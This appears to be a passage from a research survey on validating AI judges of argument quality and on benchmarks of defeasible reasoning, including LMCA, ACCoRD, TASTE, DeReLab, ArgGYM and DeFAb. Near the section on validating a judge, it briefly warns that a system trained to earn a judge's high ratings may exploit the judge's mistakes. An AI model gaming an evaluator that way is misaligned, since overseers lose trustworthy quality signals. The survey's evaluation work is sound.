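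For the first critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, Opus 4 gave a strength of 0.9, a correctness of 1 and an overall rating of 0.9. Emery Cooper, the main rater, gave 0 for all three. They agreed on everything else, including a centrality of 1. The loss, which ranges from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for the worst possible score, is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.73.

A judge can reduce this loss without understanding any arguments by guessing the typical rating. The average overall rating is a little over 0.3, so a judge that gives everything 0.3 will do better than one that gives everything 0.6. A judge can also reduce its squared error by giving less extreme ratings. Suppose experts gave only 0s and 1s and a judge was right 80 percent of the time. Its mean squared error would be 0.20 if it also answered 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answered 0.2 or 0.8, although it would be no better at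 telling good critiques from bad.

The second measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, avoids these problems by comparing critiques of the same position. If an expert rates two critiques 0.45 and 0.43 and the judge puts them in the wrong order, the penalty is 0.02. The penalty for reversing the two Aunt Dahlia critiques would be about 1. But this measure doesn't penalise a judge for rating every critique too highly. It therefore suits someone choosing the best of several arguments, but the weighted loss is better for deciding whether a single argument is good enough.

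### How far the experts agree

The raters spent about 5 to 15 minutes on each short critique, without seeing who or what had written it. When their ratings differed widely, they discussed the reasons. A rater who had overlooked something could then add a revised rating, and the dataset keeps both ratings.

To test this process, four to six people independently rated up to 52 critiques, then discussed them for seven or eight hours. They agreed to change a rating only in response to a point about the argument, not just because others disagreed. The raters' average losses against the final average rating ranged from 0.08 to 0.13 before the discussion and from 0.06 to 0.07 afterwards. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a loss of 0.17.

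The raters had an advantage in that comparison because their own ratings were part of the average. A fairer comparison uses the 209 critiques that both Emery Cooper and Caspar Oesterheld rated. Measured against Cooper's first ratings, Oesterheld's loss was 0.139 and GPT-5's was 0.208.

Much of the improvement came from rechecking. Emery Cooper rechecked most of the test set before seeing anyone else's ratings, and the distance between Cooper's ratings and the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. A team that doesn't have time for long meetings could at least have its raters check their own work.

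Most large disagreements between raters were about what a text meant. One that remained was over a critique of the position that only interference by other people limits freedom, so poverty doesn't. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth. Its objection is that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Overall ratings ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how persuasive the rater found the comparison.

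Cooper and colleagues report that raters sometimes agreed about a critique's strength while disagreeing about whether its conclusion was true. This supports their case for rating arguments. But there were only six raters, one of whom rated almost everything. They may share assumptions that other philosophers reject, and Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results.

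Another problem with the dataset is that a judge would score fairly well by merely preferring the team's style. The model-written critiques are disproportionately weak, while the team's long critiques are almost always strong. Hiding the source doesn't solve this, since it is often obvious from the prose.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

By August 2026, LMCA had grown to 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. That month, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues combined it with two other tests in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (2026). LMCA makes up 60 percent of the index. The rest is split equally between ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent, and DTBench, which has 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory. A score of 0 on any of the three tests corresponds to random guessing.

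According to the research group Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. Because experts' ratings contain noise, even an ideal judge would score only about 85. The other two tests have ceilings of about 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). On August 10, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 ± 2.1.

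Scores had been rising steadily since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate about a year later. DTBench is already nearly saturated, with Claude Fable 5 answering 98 percent of its questions correctly. Most of the room left for improvement is in LMCA and ACCoRD.

For someone choosing a judge, the LMCA score matters more than the index, because a model can be good at decision theory and bad at rating arguments. But a high LMCA score doesn't show that a 0.9 from the model means the same as a 0.9 from an expert. The score is based on correlation, which wouldn't change if the model added 0.2 to every rating.

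### What consistency can show

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) checks whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, so it needs no expert ratings or answer key. One instance of a model gives the probability of a claim, P(A), and another gives the probability that both this claim and a second one are true, P(A and B). Both claims can be true only if the first is, so P(A) must be at least as high as P(A and B). Using separate instances prevents the model from adjusting one answer to fit the other. The dataset has nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types, some of them about preferences instead of probabilities. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers checked and approved themselves.

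Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that the release caused the slowdown, and another instance gives 0.70 that the release caused it by overloading the database. The more detailed explanation can't be more probable, though it may sound more convincing. At least one of the answers must be off by 0.05 or more, because they would have to move a total of 0.10 to be consistent. This check detects the error without anyone knowing what happened to the servers, but it doesn't show which answer is wrong.

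Passing the check is much weaker evidence, since consistent beliefs can still be inaccurate. A model that answers 0.5 to every question always satisfies this constraint. Consistency checks are therefore most useful for finding topics on which to distrust a model. Cooper and colleagues similarly treat inconsistency on a set of questions as a reason not to trust the model's reasoning there by default.

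### Training a judge on expert ratings

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* used LMCA to improve a judge. The starting model was Qwen 3.6-27B, which is much smaller than the leading models, and it was asked to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The final rating was the average of all ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each, rather than the digit it chose. If the model put 60 percent on 2 and 40 percent on 7, the rating was 4. This method gives the same rating every time and avoids the compute needed to generate a chain of thought.

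They then trained the model to put most of its probability near the expert's rating, penalizing large misses more than small ones. Training on the average alone would have let the model match a middling rating by splitting its probability between 0 and 9.

The trained model ranked unseen critiques better than the original model did in all five splits of the data into training and test sets. It closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. Most of the gain came from recognising bad critiques. One test set included 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original model gave 0.9 or more to 29 percent of the 58 model-written critiques and 10 percent of the 42 human-written ones. The trained model rated none of the 100 that high.

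When good arguments are rare, a judge with a 29 percent error rate can give most of its high scores to bad ones. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 model-written critiques are good, and that a judge scores 80 of those at 0.9 or more. If it also scores 29 percent of the 900 bad ones that high, that adds 261, and 77 percent of the high-scoring critiques are bad. The trained model would do much better, but its zero errors out of 58 are still compatible with a true error rate of about 5 percent. At that rate, 45 of 125 high-scoring critiques would be bad.

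The original model may have given high ratings to fluent, confident prose even when the reasoning was poor. But the LMCA team had also used model judges to select some of the model-written critiques, which could explain the high ratings because the bad critiques in the dataset were partly those that judges tend to overrate.

The researchers tested the trained model on reworded critiques to find out whether it had merely learned to recognise a style. It still did better than the original model. On Mandarin translations, it did worse than the original model in two of the five splits. On one split, training with twelve passes through the data instead of three lowered the ranking error from 0.076 to 0.053 in English and from 0.084 to 0.055 in Mandarin.

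The rewording test shows that the gains didn't depend on exact wording, but the researchers point out that they could still depend on cues that survive rewording. A critique that gives a detailed example, for instance, will usually still give one after a rewrite. The original model already rated critiques almost the same after rewording, even while it was overrating bad ones, so stable ratings are necessary for a good judge but not sufficient.

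### Where model judges do worse

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling on scores, and the test's 92 pairs use only the labels they felt strongly confident about. Estimated agreement among humans was 77 percent, while Claude Fable 5 matched the researchers' preference in 60 percent of pairs.

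A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would usually score between about 40 and 60 percent. Fable 5's result is at the edge of that range and clearly below the human figure.

One reader of the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had made enough effort. By the reader's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. More effort might raise both figures. The tasks also differ, because an LMCA critique often contains a definite mistake that a careful reader can find, while judging a research proposal involves predicting whether the work will be worth doing. A good LMCA score is therefore poor evidence that a model can choose between plans.

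Models can also identify which side an argument supports without rating its strength reliably. *Belief Engine* (Yang, Flechtner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks how arguments should change a simulated debater's opinion. On 97 short arguments, a language model identified the correct side in 94 cases, but its strength scores correlated at only 0.089 with quality ratings from paid online crowdworkers. A smaller model trained on ratings of the same kind reached a correlation of 0.720 on the full sample of 100.

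The low correlation is a reason not to ask a model for a number between 0 and 1 and use it as a measure of an argument's strength, though it doesn't show that the crowdworkers were right. Yang and colleagues note that quality ratings don't establish how much an argument should change someone's mind, and a well-written argument may justify only a small change.

Whose ratings a judge should match is an even bigger problem in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, 2026). Motivated reasoning means reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants. Pate and colleagues gave ten models, most of them small or old by 2026 standards, the materials from four studies of political opinion. In two of the studies, people had rated arguments for and against policies such as oil drilling and tax cuts. Pate and colleagues compared the models' ratings with people's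 using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. In one study, the models with enough responses scored between 0.23 and 0.52. In the other, they scored between −0.08 and 0.18, and none of those correlations was statistically significant.

Pate and colleagues conclude from the low correlations that models can't assess the strength of messages as people do. The correlations are good evidence that these models can't stand in for voters, but much weaker evidence that they misjudge arguments. The original studies were designed to influence people's ratings, for example by telling them how far apart the political parties were on the issue. A judge that ignored this information would disagree with the participants and might be right to.

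They also compared each rater's support for a policy with that rater's own ratings of the arguments, a test that doesn't require agreement with anyone else. People's support closely followed their ratings, with a tau of 0.79 in one study and 0.90 in the other. The models' tau values ranged from 0.38 to 0.77 in the first study and from 0.19 to 0.66 in the second. For some models, support for a policy had little to do with how they had rated the arguments.

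### Comparing arguments in pairs

Many people find it easier to say which of two arguments is better than to give each a score. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores. It gives each argument i a positive number γᵢ, and the probability that a rater prefers argument i to argument j is

P(i preferred to j) = γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ)

If raters prefer A to B three times in four, and B to C three times in four, their scores are in the ratio 9:3:1. The model predicts that raters would prefer A to C nine times in ten, even if nobody has compared those two directly.

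Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested how well models can make these choices. They gave 12 openly downloadable models 13,952 pairs, drawn from 1,271 arguments on 20 topics. The models judged which argument had better logic, which was more persuasive, and which did more to resolve the disagreement. Given the options A, B or a tie, the best model, Llama-70B, made the same choice as a crowdworker 53 percent of the time. Its Bradley-Terry scores correlated at 0.47 with those from the crowdworkers' choices.

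Ocampo and colleagues also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.493 for Llama-70B and call it moderate agreement. This figure seems too high. Random guessing should score about 0, but they report 0.29 for random guessing and between 0.41 and 0.44 for always giving the most common answer. If Llama-70B chose each of the three options about as often as people did, the standard formula would give it a kappa of about 0.2.

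The models were mostly consistent from one run to the next, but this had little to do with accuracy. Olmo2-7B gave identical answers in all three runs, yet its ranking had about zero correlation with people's. It tended to choose whichever argument came second. At the other extreme, Mistral-22B gave the same answer three times on only 35 percent of pairs when its prompt included examples. The paper's summary describes the models as stable because at most 7.75 percent of cases produced different labels, but that figure counts only pairs where the three runs gave three different answers.

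Scores from Llama-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also correlated more strongly with each other (about 0.83) than with the human scores (less than 0.5). A second model's agreement is therefore only weak confirmation of the first model's verdict, since both may be making the same mistakes.

It is unclear how good 53 percent agreement is. Only one crowdworker judged each pair, so nobody knows how often two people would have made the same choice.

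### Court judgments as rubrics

Court judgments already contain detailed expert assessments of competing arguments. *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2026) turns them into about 24,000 test cases. Each judgment becomes a tree containing the two sides' arguments and the court's conclusion on each issue. The tree serves as a rubric for a model's reasoning about the same case, with separate scores for how many of the issues the model covers and how many it gets right.

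Defeasible reasoning is better judged with two scores, one for whether a justification covers the relevant issues and one for whether it handles those it covers correctly, because an argument can fail by leaving something out. Suppose a landlord sues for unpaid rent and the court considers five issues, one of which is whether the landlord's failure to repair the heating excused the tenant from paying. A model that discusses three of the other issues and agrees with the court on all three has reasoned correctly about those three. But if the heating issue decided the case, the model has missed the most important defeater.

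Lee and colleagues found that both coverage and correctness strongly affect how well models reason about the law. Giving models access to relevant documents improved their reasoning overall. Training them with the rubrics as a reward made them more correct but reduced their coverage. This may be because a model makes fewer mistakes when it raises fewer issues, a possibility worth checking wherever a rubric serves as a reward.

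A court's reasoning is still not ground truth in the way a server log is. A higher court may overturn the decision, and courts mostly address the points the parties raise, so a model could get no credit for a good argument that nobody made in court.

### How to validate a model judge

Suppose a company wants a model judge to rate how well the stated reasons support its AI system's diagnoses. Before relying on the ratings, it should find out how closely any judge could match human ratings. At least two engineers should independently rate every justification in a test set. If each engineer's rating is the justification's true quality plus some independent error, the correlation between the two engineers' ratings is the share of variation that comes from quality, and the correlation between true quality and one engineer's ratings is the square root of that share. If the engineers' ratings correlate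 at 0.72, a perfect judge's ratings would correlate with either engineer's at √0.72, or about 0.85. A judge that reaches 0.72 agrees with an engineer as well as another engineer does, but could still improve. If the engineers share a blind spot, though, their errors aren't independent, and the ceiling partly measures agreement with that blind spot.

The test should also include experts whose ratings played no part in training the judge, writing its prompt or choosing it over other models. Otherwise a judge may score well just by having learned one person's taste. This is a particular concern with LMCA, because Emery Cooper rated nearly all of the critiques. The justifications should be new as well, since a judge trained on one critique of a position may rate other critiques of that position more accurately.

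The company can rewrite the justifications to test whether ratings depend too much on style or too little on the quality of the argument. In one set, it changes the style and keeps the argument, for example by putting an engineer's blunt but sound diagnosis into polished chatbot prose, and the ratings should barely change. In the other set, it keeps the style and plants flaws in the argument, as in the protocol for human assessors, and the ratings should fall. The untrained Qwen model would probably have passed the first test, and only the second could have shown whether its ratings depended on the quality of the reasoning.

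Repeated runs show how much of a rating is noise. If single ratings vary with a standard deviation of 0.12, the average of nine independent runs has a standard deviation of 0.04. When comparing two arguments, the company should also reverse their order, which would have exposed Olmo2-7B's preference for whichever came second. Averaging can't correct a consistent error, such as the untrained Qwen model's average rating of 0.72 for bad model-written critiques.

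The company should report the results separately for different kinds of justification, because an overall correlation can hide a serious problem with one kind, especially fluent justifications with weak arguments. It should also repeat the tests whenever the AI system that writes the diagnoses changes. If the company trains that system to earn high ratings from the judge, the system may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. Engineers should therefore keep rating a random sample of new diagnoses, plus some of those the judge rated highest.

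## Building tests of defeasible reasoning with computable answers

Experts take several minutes to rate an argument, and they often disagree. For some kinds of defeasible reasoning, a program can instead compute the correct answer to a problem, so researchers can generate thousands of problems and mark the answers automatically.

Earlier tests were mostly fixed sets of questions. δ-NLI (2020) tests whether a model can tell if new evidence strengthens or weakens an everyday inference, BoardgameQA (2023) tests reasoning with conflicting information from sources of different rank, and Belief-R (2024) tests whether a model withdraws an earlier conclusion. Fixed questions can leak into training data, and they eventually become too easy as models improve. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, scored 93 percent on BoardgameQA and 82 percent on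 δ-NLI, but only 50 percent on Belief-R, where it almost never withdrew a conclusion that new evidence had undermined.

### Choosing what counts as right

A test designer first chooses a formal system that determines the right answer. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2025) used Dung's theory of which arguments are acceptable. In their puzzles, the solver should believe a witness unless someone testifies that the witness is lying. Suppose Alice says that the train is late, Bob and Charlie each say that Alice is lying, and Dan says that Charlie is lying. Dan's testimony discredits Charlie's, but nobody challenges Bob, so the solver should not believe Alice.

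Anyone who accepts the puzzle's rules must accept this answer. But the rules also settle questions on which reasonable people disagree. For example, they let Bob's word defeat Alice's even if Alice is a station manager and Bob has never seen the train.

DEFREASING, a set of about 95,000 questions about animals, shows how far the official answers can differ from people's judgements. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, derived its labels from a theory of generalisations and from experiments on how people reason. In one example, cats sleep in trees and a wumox is a cat, so wumoxes sleep in trees. The solver then receives one more piece of information:

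| New information | Official effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|
| Leopards are cats, and they sleep in trees | Strengthens it |
| Koalas are not cats, and they sleep in trees | Strengthens it |
| Cheetahs are cats, and they do not sleep in trees | Weakens it |
| Dogs are not cats, and they do not sleep in trees | None |
| Cats sleep in beds | None |

People who answered 390 of the questions agreed with the official labels 79 percent of the time. On questions like the one about koalas, they agreed with each other only half the time. They also disagreed about some exceptions, such as whether "moose that have lost their teeth" count against the conclusion that another kind of moose has teeth. Agreement with the labels rose to 96 percent when these two types of question were removed. A model that disagrees with the labels on these types may be reasoning as many people do.

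The twelve models that Allaway and McKeown tested had more basic problems. Llama 3 was nearly perfect on questions like the one about leopards but got almost none of the dog questions right, because it rarely answered that information had no effect. GPT-4 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 100 percent on the dog questions and 1 percent on the simplest leopard questions. The best overall macro-F1 was 0.64.

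### Generating problems without giving away the answer

Once the rules are fixed, a program can generate structures of any size, so the difficulty is adjustable. But the structures can also contain patterns that let a model solve the problem without the intended reasoning. If each witness accuses only the previous one, the solver should believe the first witness when the number of witnesses is odd and disbelieve them when it is even. OpenAI's o1-preview, the only reasoning model in the study, solved all 75 single-line puzzles it received and sometimes pointed out this pattern when explaining its answer.

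Branching puzzles remove the odd-even shortcut. Steging and colleagues generated all 508 structures of their chosen type with up to 15 witnesses, and wrote five puzzles for each. But the right answer was "yes" in only 9 percent of the puzzles, so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 91 percent. The best of the six models that took the full test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 87 percent. The researchers therefore relied mainly on a correlation measure that gives no credit for a constant answer. A simpler precaution is to generate equal numbers of "yes" and "no" puzzles and to run a few crude programs on the test before any model takes it.

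Putting the structure into words creates further problems. Given the four witnesses in the order above, GPT-4o followed the line from Alice to Charlie to Dan, ignored Bob, and wrongly answered "yes". With the order reversed, it took Bob into account and answered "no", but it also concluded that the train was not late. The puzzle's rules justify only disbelieving Alice, so GPT-4o made the familiar mistake of treating lost support as evidence for the opposite. Marking only the yes-or-no answer still gives it full credit. The wording contributes to the mistake, since calling Alice a liar suggests that what she said is false.

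### Blocking recall with invented words

A model can answer from memory that penguins do not fly, without using the premises. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) prevent this in *DERELAB* by using invented names such as "Kitylu" and "Deraw". Their software, DeReLab, builds the names from common letter patterns and discards any that are real English words. It can also generate new problems whenever the old ones might have entered a model's training data.

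Invented words may make a problem harder in ways unrelated to defeasible reasoning. Sadhu and colleagues tested seven models on the same problems with invented names and with real ones. The names made little consistent difference on chains of rules or single-line hierarchies. On branching hierarchies, all seven models did better with real names, by 2 to 24 percentage points. The researchers conclude that unfamiliar names do not explain their results. That seems right for the chains but doubtful for the branching hierarchies, where real names may help a model keep track of which things belong together.

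More generally, nobody has background knowledge about invented terms such as Kitylus and Deraws, so nobody can think of an exception that the text has not supplied. An engineer uses such knowledge to think of the marketing email or the traffic peak that could explain a slow web service.

### Revealing evidence in stages

DeReLab tests whether a model changes its answer at the right time. Each conversation starts with some facts, some rules that hold "generally", and a claim. New facts then arrive one at a time, and after each one the model answers whether the information so far supports the claim. In a simplified example, the Zibber is a tool, tools are generally metallic, and metallic objects generally sink. Expert A is more reliable than Expert B, and the claim is that the Zibber sinks.

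| New information | Does the information support the claim? | Effect of the update |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Yes | |
| The Zibber is yellow | Yes | None |
| Expert B says the Zibber is not metallic | No | Weakens |
| Expert A says the Zibber is metallic | Yes | Strengthens |

In hierarchies, a property passes from a class to its subclasses unless something blocks it. A program finds the right answer at each stage by following the paths from the object to the property. If two paths conflict, the more specific one determines the answer, and if neither is more specific, the answer is "unknown". In branching hierarchies, the model also has to ignore facts about neighbouring branches. Llama 3.1 8B wrongly changed its answer after 36 percent of these irrelevant updates on the easier problems, while GPT-5.1 did so after fewer than 1 percent.

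The main test has 900 conversations, 150 for each combination of three structures and two difficulty levels, with 18,390 questions in total. Presenting the evidence in stages shows where a model went wrong, which a single final answer would not. The questions within a conversation are not independent, because one misunderstanding can spoil many answers, so Sadhu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty of their main results by resampling whole conversations. They also generated 20 fresh sets of easier problems and found that the scores barely changed between sets.

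### Do models favour evidence that supports their answer?

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. To measure it, Sadhu and colleagues looked at the updates that arrived just after a model had answered "yes". The bias gap is the model's accuracy after supporting updates minus its accuracy after defeating ones. For GPT-5.1 on chains of default rules, the gap is 93.5 points (97.0 − 3.5).

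The table gives the results for all ten configurations. The fourth column shows how often the model correctly said, in answer to a separate question, that a defeating update weakened the claim.

| Model | Right after supporting update (%) | Right after defeating update (%) | Bias gap, default rules (points) | Called the defeating update weakening (%) | Bias gap, hierarchies (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
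| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 | 94 | 64.3 | 25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 | 67 | 80.3 | 30 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 | 67 | 95.4 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 97.8 | 38.1 | 60 | 0.0 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.7 | 14.9 | 55 | 85.1 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3 | 54.9 | 22 | 66.5 | 48 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.4 | 90.7 | 9 | 97.0 | 25 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 95.0 | 86.8 | 8 | 88.7 | 18 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 88.1 | 87.3 | 1 | 70.8 | 7 |
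| Gemma 4 26B | 95.4 | 96.1 | −1 | 73.2 | 31 |

GPT-5-mini classified 95 percent of the defeating updates as weakening the claim but gave the right new answer after only 20 percent of them. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar gap. Sadhu and colleagues describe such models as knowing the right answer but not outputting it.

They qualified this by reversing the order of the two questions for six models, so that each model judged an update's effect before answering about the claim. Gemma 4 31B's recognition of weakening updates fell from 97 to 26 percent, which suggests that its earlier answers about the effect depended on answering about the claim first. The bias gap stayed about the same or grew in all six models, and Gemma 4 26B's rose from −1 to 26 points. The six did not include GPT-5-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, the two clearest cases of the split.

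The gap alone does not prove confirmation bias, because a model that always answered "yes" would have a gap of 100 points. New evidence that restores a claim after a model has answered "no" can distinguish confirmation bias from a bias towards "yes". A model with confirmation bias would stay with "no", while a model biased towards "yes" would switch readily. DeReLab generates such updates, but the bias analysis leaves them out.

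The marking may also be too strict. Learning that the Zibber is not metallic removes the reason to think it sinks, but doesn't show that it floats. The official answer is "no" because the question is about support, but DeReLab marks "unknown" wrong even though it would be a defensible reply. This could account for some of GPT-5-mini's errors. In chains where the right answer changed between the first question and the last, the model wrongly ended on its original answer only 2 percent of the time.

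Thinking before answering made a large difference. The instructions told models to output only the answer word, so those without a separate reasoning stage had to answer immediately. Letting Qwen3-32B think first cut its gap on default rules from 67 points to 1. The large gaps are therefore mostly evidence about models that answer immediately, though GPT-5-mini is an exception.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that models can favour their own hypotheses. In its experiment, a model sees three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes other triples, learns whether each one fits, and tries to name the rule. Suppose the numbers are 2, 4 and 6, and the model suspects "even numbers rising by two". If the rule is merely "rising numbers", the model can discover its mistake by proposing 1, 5 and 20, but not by proposing 8, 10 and 12, which fit both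 rules. Eleven models often proposed triples that fitted their own hypothesis. Prompts that encouraged them to look for counterexamples raised their average success rate from 42 to 56 percent. For a slow web service, the equivalent instruction would be to look for a slowdown that happened without a release.

### Analysing a whole dispute

Deciding whether one conclusion stands is only part of judging a justification. ArgGYM splits the work into 12 tasks, all within ASPIC+. Six involve analysis, such as tracing the steps that support a claim or identifying the defeaters that make it fail. In the other six, the model has to change the dispute, for example by adding rules that rescue a claim under attack. The test has 1,440 problems, with two for each combination of the 12 tasks, 15 levels of complexity and four ways of ranking arguments.

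A fault in the program that computes the answers would corrupt every score, so Deveci and colleagues compared it with one that other researchers had written independently. The two programs agreed on the status of every claim in 11,400 evaluations. They differed only on whether two rules with identical content count as one. This difference might affect 625 model answers, and re-marking those answers changed three verdicts.

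The researchers tested 18 models, most of them at several reasoning settings. The table shows how often some of them solved a problem completely, each at its best setting:

| Model | All problems (%) | Levels 1–5 (%) | Levels 11–15 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 | 88.1 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 45.0 | 57.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 39.3 | 58.8 | 26.2 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 29.0 | 45.2 | 16.0 |
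| Qwen3.5 4B | 22.4 | 40.6 | 10.2 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Models score much higher with partial credit. When Qwen3.5 27B had to give the status of several claims at once, its complete success rate fell from 72.5 percent at the lowest levels to 10 percent at the highest, but its partial score fell only from 95 to 85. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94 with partial credit for diagnosing why a claim fails, the task closest to checking a justification, but got the whole diagnosis right only 57.5 percent of the time. Complete success matters more if one missed defeater could reverse the verdict.

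Marking rules can also cause a good answer to fail. In one pair of ArgGYM tasks, the model has to defend the opposite of a given claim, and the second version also permits rules without exceptions. Gemini's success fell from 87 percent on the first version to 60 percent on the second, although the extra freedom should make the task easier. The second version allows shorter solutions. ArgGYM rejects any answer more than twice as long as the shortest solution its generator found, so some answers that would pass in the first version are too long for the second.

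Because a program can mark any new problem, the test can also train models. Deveci and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5 4B for solving newly generated problems, and the share it solved completely on a separate set rose from 20.4 to 53.3 percent. On levels harder than any in its training, the share rose from 6 to 38 percent. Most of the improvement was in changing disputes, where success rose from 24 to 80 percent, while in analysis it rose only from 16 to 27 percent. The model never improved on one type of problem, because it almost never solved that type during training and so received almost no reward to learn from.

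### Finding the right exception

When a rule fails, someone has to decide how broad the exception should be. Suppose rolling back a release does not restore speed because the release changed the database. The exception to the rule that rollbacks normally help could cover only that release, every release, or releases that change the database. Excluding only that release would not help explain the next failure, and excluding every release would discard a useful rule.

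*DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) tried to test defeasible reasoning with rules from a biological database. A model had to supply a missing fact, supply a missing rule, or add an exception that withdrew one prediction and left the others intact. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 336 tasks with both prompt styles tested, but simple programs also solved them all. An exception that named only the observed case was enough to pass, so a solver never had to find the category that explained it.

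Of the other four models' 1,054 failures, only 36 were well-formed answers that missed the target. The rest broke the format rules or ran out of space. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 tasks with one prompt style and all 336 with the other. Overall scores alone would have made these results look like differences in reasoning. Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez have designed a harder version in which the exception must also cover other relevant cases, but they have not yet finished building it.

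*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) tests whether a model's description of exceptions holds on new cases. Each of its 600 problems contains several small collections of objects and a default rule that some of the objects break. The model writes one general condition that identifies the exceptions. A solver then checks that the rule holds for everything else and counts the exceptions, since a model could otherwise succeed by exempting every object. Any condition that works is acceptable. The solver also applies the same condition to five new collections.

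| Model | Condition works on the collections shown (%) | Condition works on new collections (%) | Average length of condition (symbols) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99 | 62 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98 | 70 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 96 | 81 | 11 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95 | 82 | 11 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85 | 25 | 66 |

GPT-5.4 made the fewest unnecessary exceptions in the collections it saw, but its conditions were long and often tailored to those collections. Even the conditions that still worked on new collections typically made about one more unnecessary exception per collection than before. The new collections were not harder, since Batzoglou had chosen only the original ones to defeat simple shortcuts. The drop in performance is therefore good evidence that many of the conditions did not capture a general pattern.

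### Does success carry over to real arguments?

The main objection to all these tests is that a model that does well in a formal game may still judge real arguments poorly. This objection is serious because in nearly all of these problems, the text supplies every relevant fact and the solver can take the rules for granted. The engineer with the slow web service, by contrast, has to think of the release schedule, find out whether it is accurate, and estimate how much it weakens the argument. A model could score 100 percent on DeReLab without being able to do any of this.

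Some evidence suggests that the skills are related. Deveci and colleagues tested twelve model configurations and found that those with higher ArgGYM scores also tended to score higher on δ-NLI, which uses everyday language (rank correlation 0.82). However, more capable models tend to do better at most tasks, so general ability could explain this correlation without a shared skill in defeasible reasoning. The correlation between ArgGYM and DEFREASING scores was −0.38, but this is weak evidence against a shared skill because twelve configurations could produce such a figure by chance and people dispute some of DEFREASING's labels.

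Training is a better test because it changes one model and leaves everything else the same. After Qwen3.5 4B gained 33 points on ArgGYM, its scores on other tests of defeasible reasoning changed much less:

| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA | 92.8 | 93.9 |
| LogicNMR (default rules with updates) | 94.1 | 95.5 |
| δ-NLI | 82.4 | 84.4 |
| DEFREASING | 70.0 | 70.2 |
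| Belief-R | 49.9 | 49.6 |

BoardgameQA and LogicNMR left little room for improvement, and on BoardgameQA's deepest problems the gain was 4.4 points. Part of the gain on δ-NLI came from the model giving readable answers more often. On a set of questions about exceptions and priorities from another test, LogicBench, the trained model did 2 points worse. This was a single training run of one small model, so a larger model or a different mix of tasks might transfer more. For now, though, the evidence favours the objection, because training on the formal game mostly improved performance in that game and did not improve performance on Belief-R, which tests withdrawing a conclusion.

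A high score on these tests is therefore only weak evidence that a model can judge a justification. A low score is stronger evidence that it can't, provided that the failures come from the reasoning and not from the format, because a model that loses track of four witnesses is unlikely to handle a long incident report. To measure how well the tests predict this ability, a team could give several models both a generated test and real past cases with planted flaws, and check whether the same models do well on both.

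### How quickly the results age

The studies tested very different generations of models:

| Test | Most capable models tested | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| DEFREASING | GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 | Macro-F1 of 0.64 |
| Witness puzzles | o1-preview | All 75 single-line puzzles, and 92 percent of 262 branching ones that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed |
| ABD | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 | 82 percent of conditions work on new collections |
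| DeReLab | GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-32B with thinking | Bias gap of about 1 point on default rules with thinking |
| ArgGYM | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.4 percent solved completely |
| DeFAb | GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | All 336 tasks |

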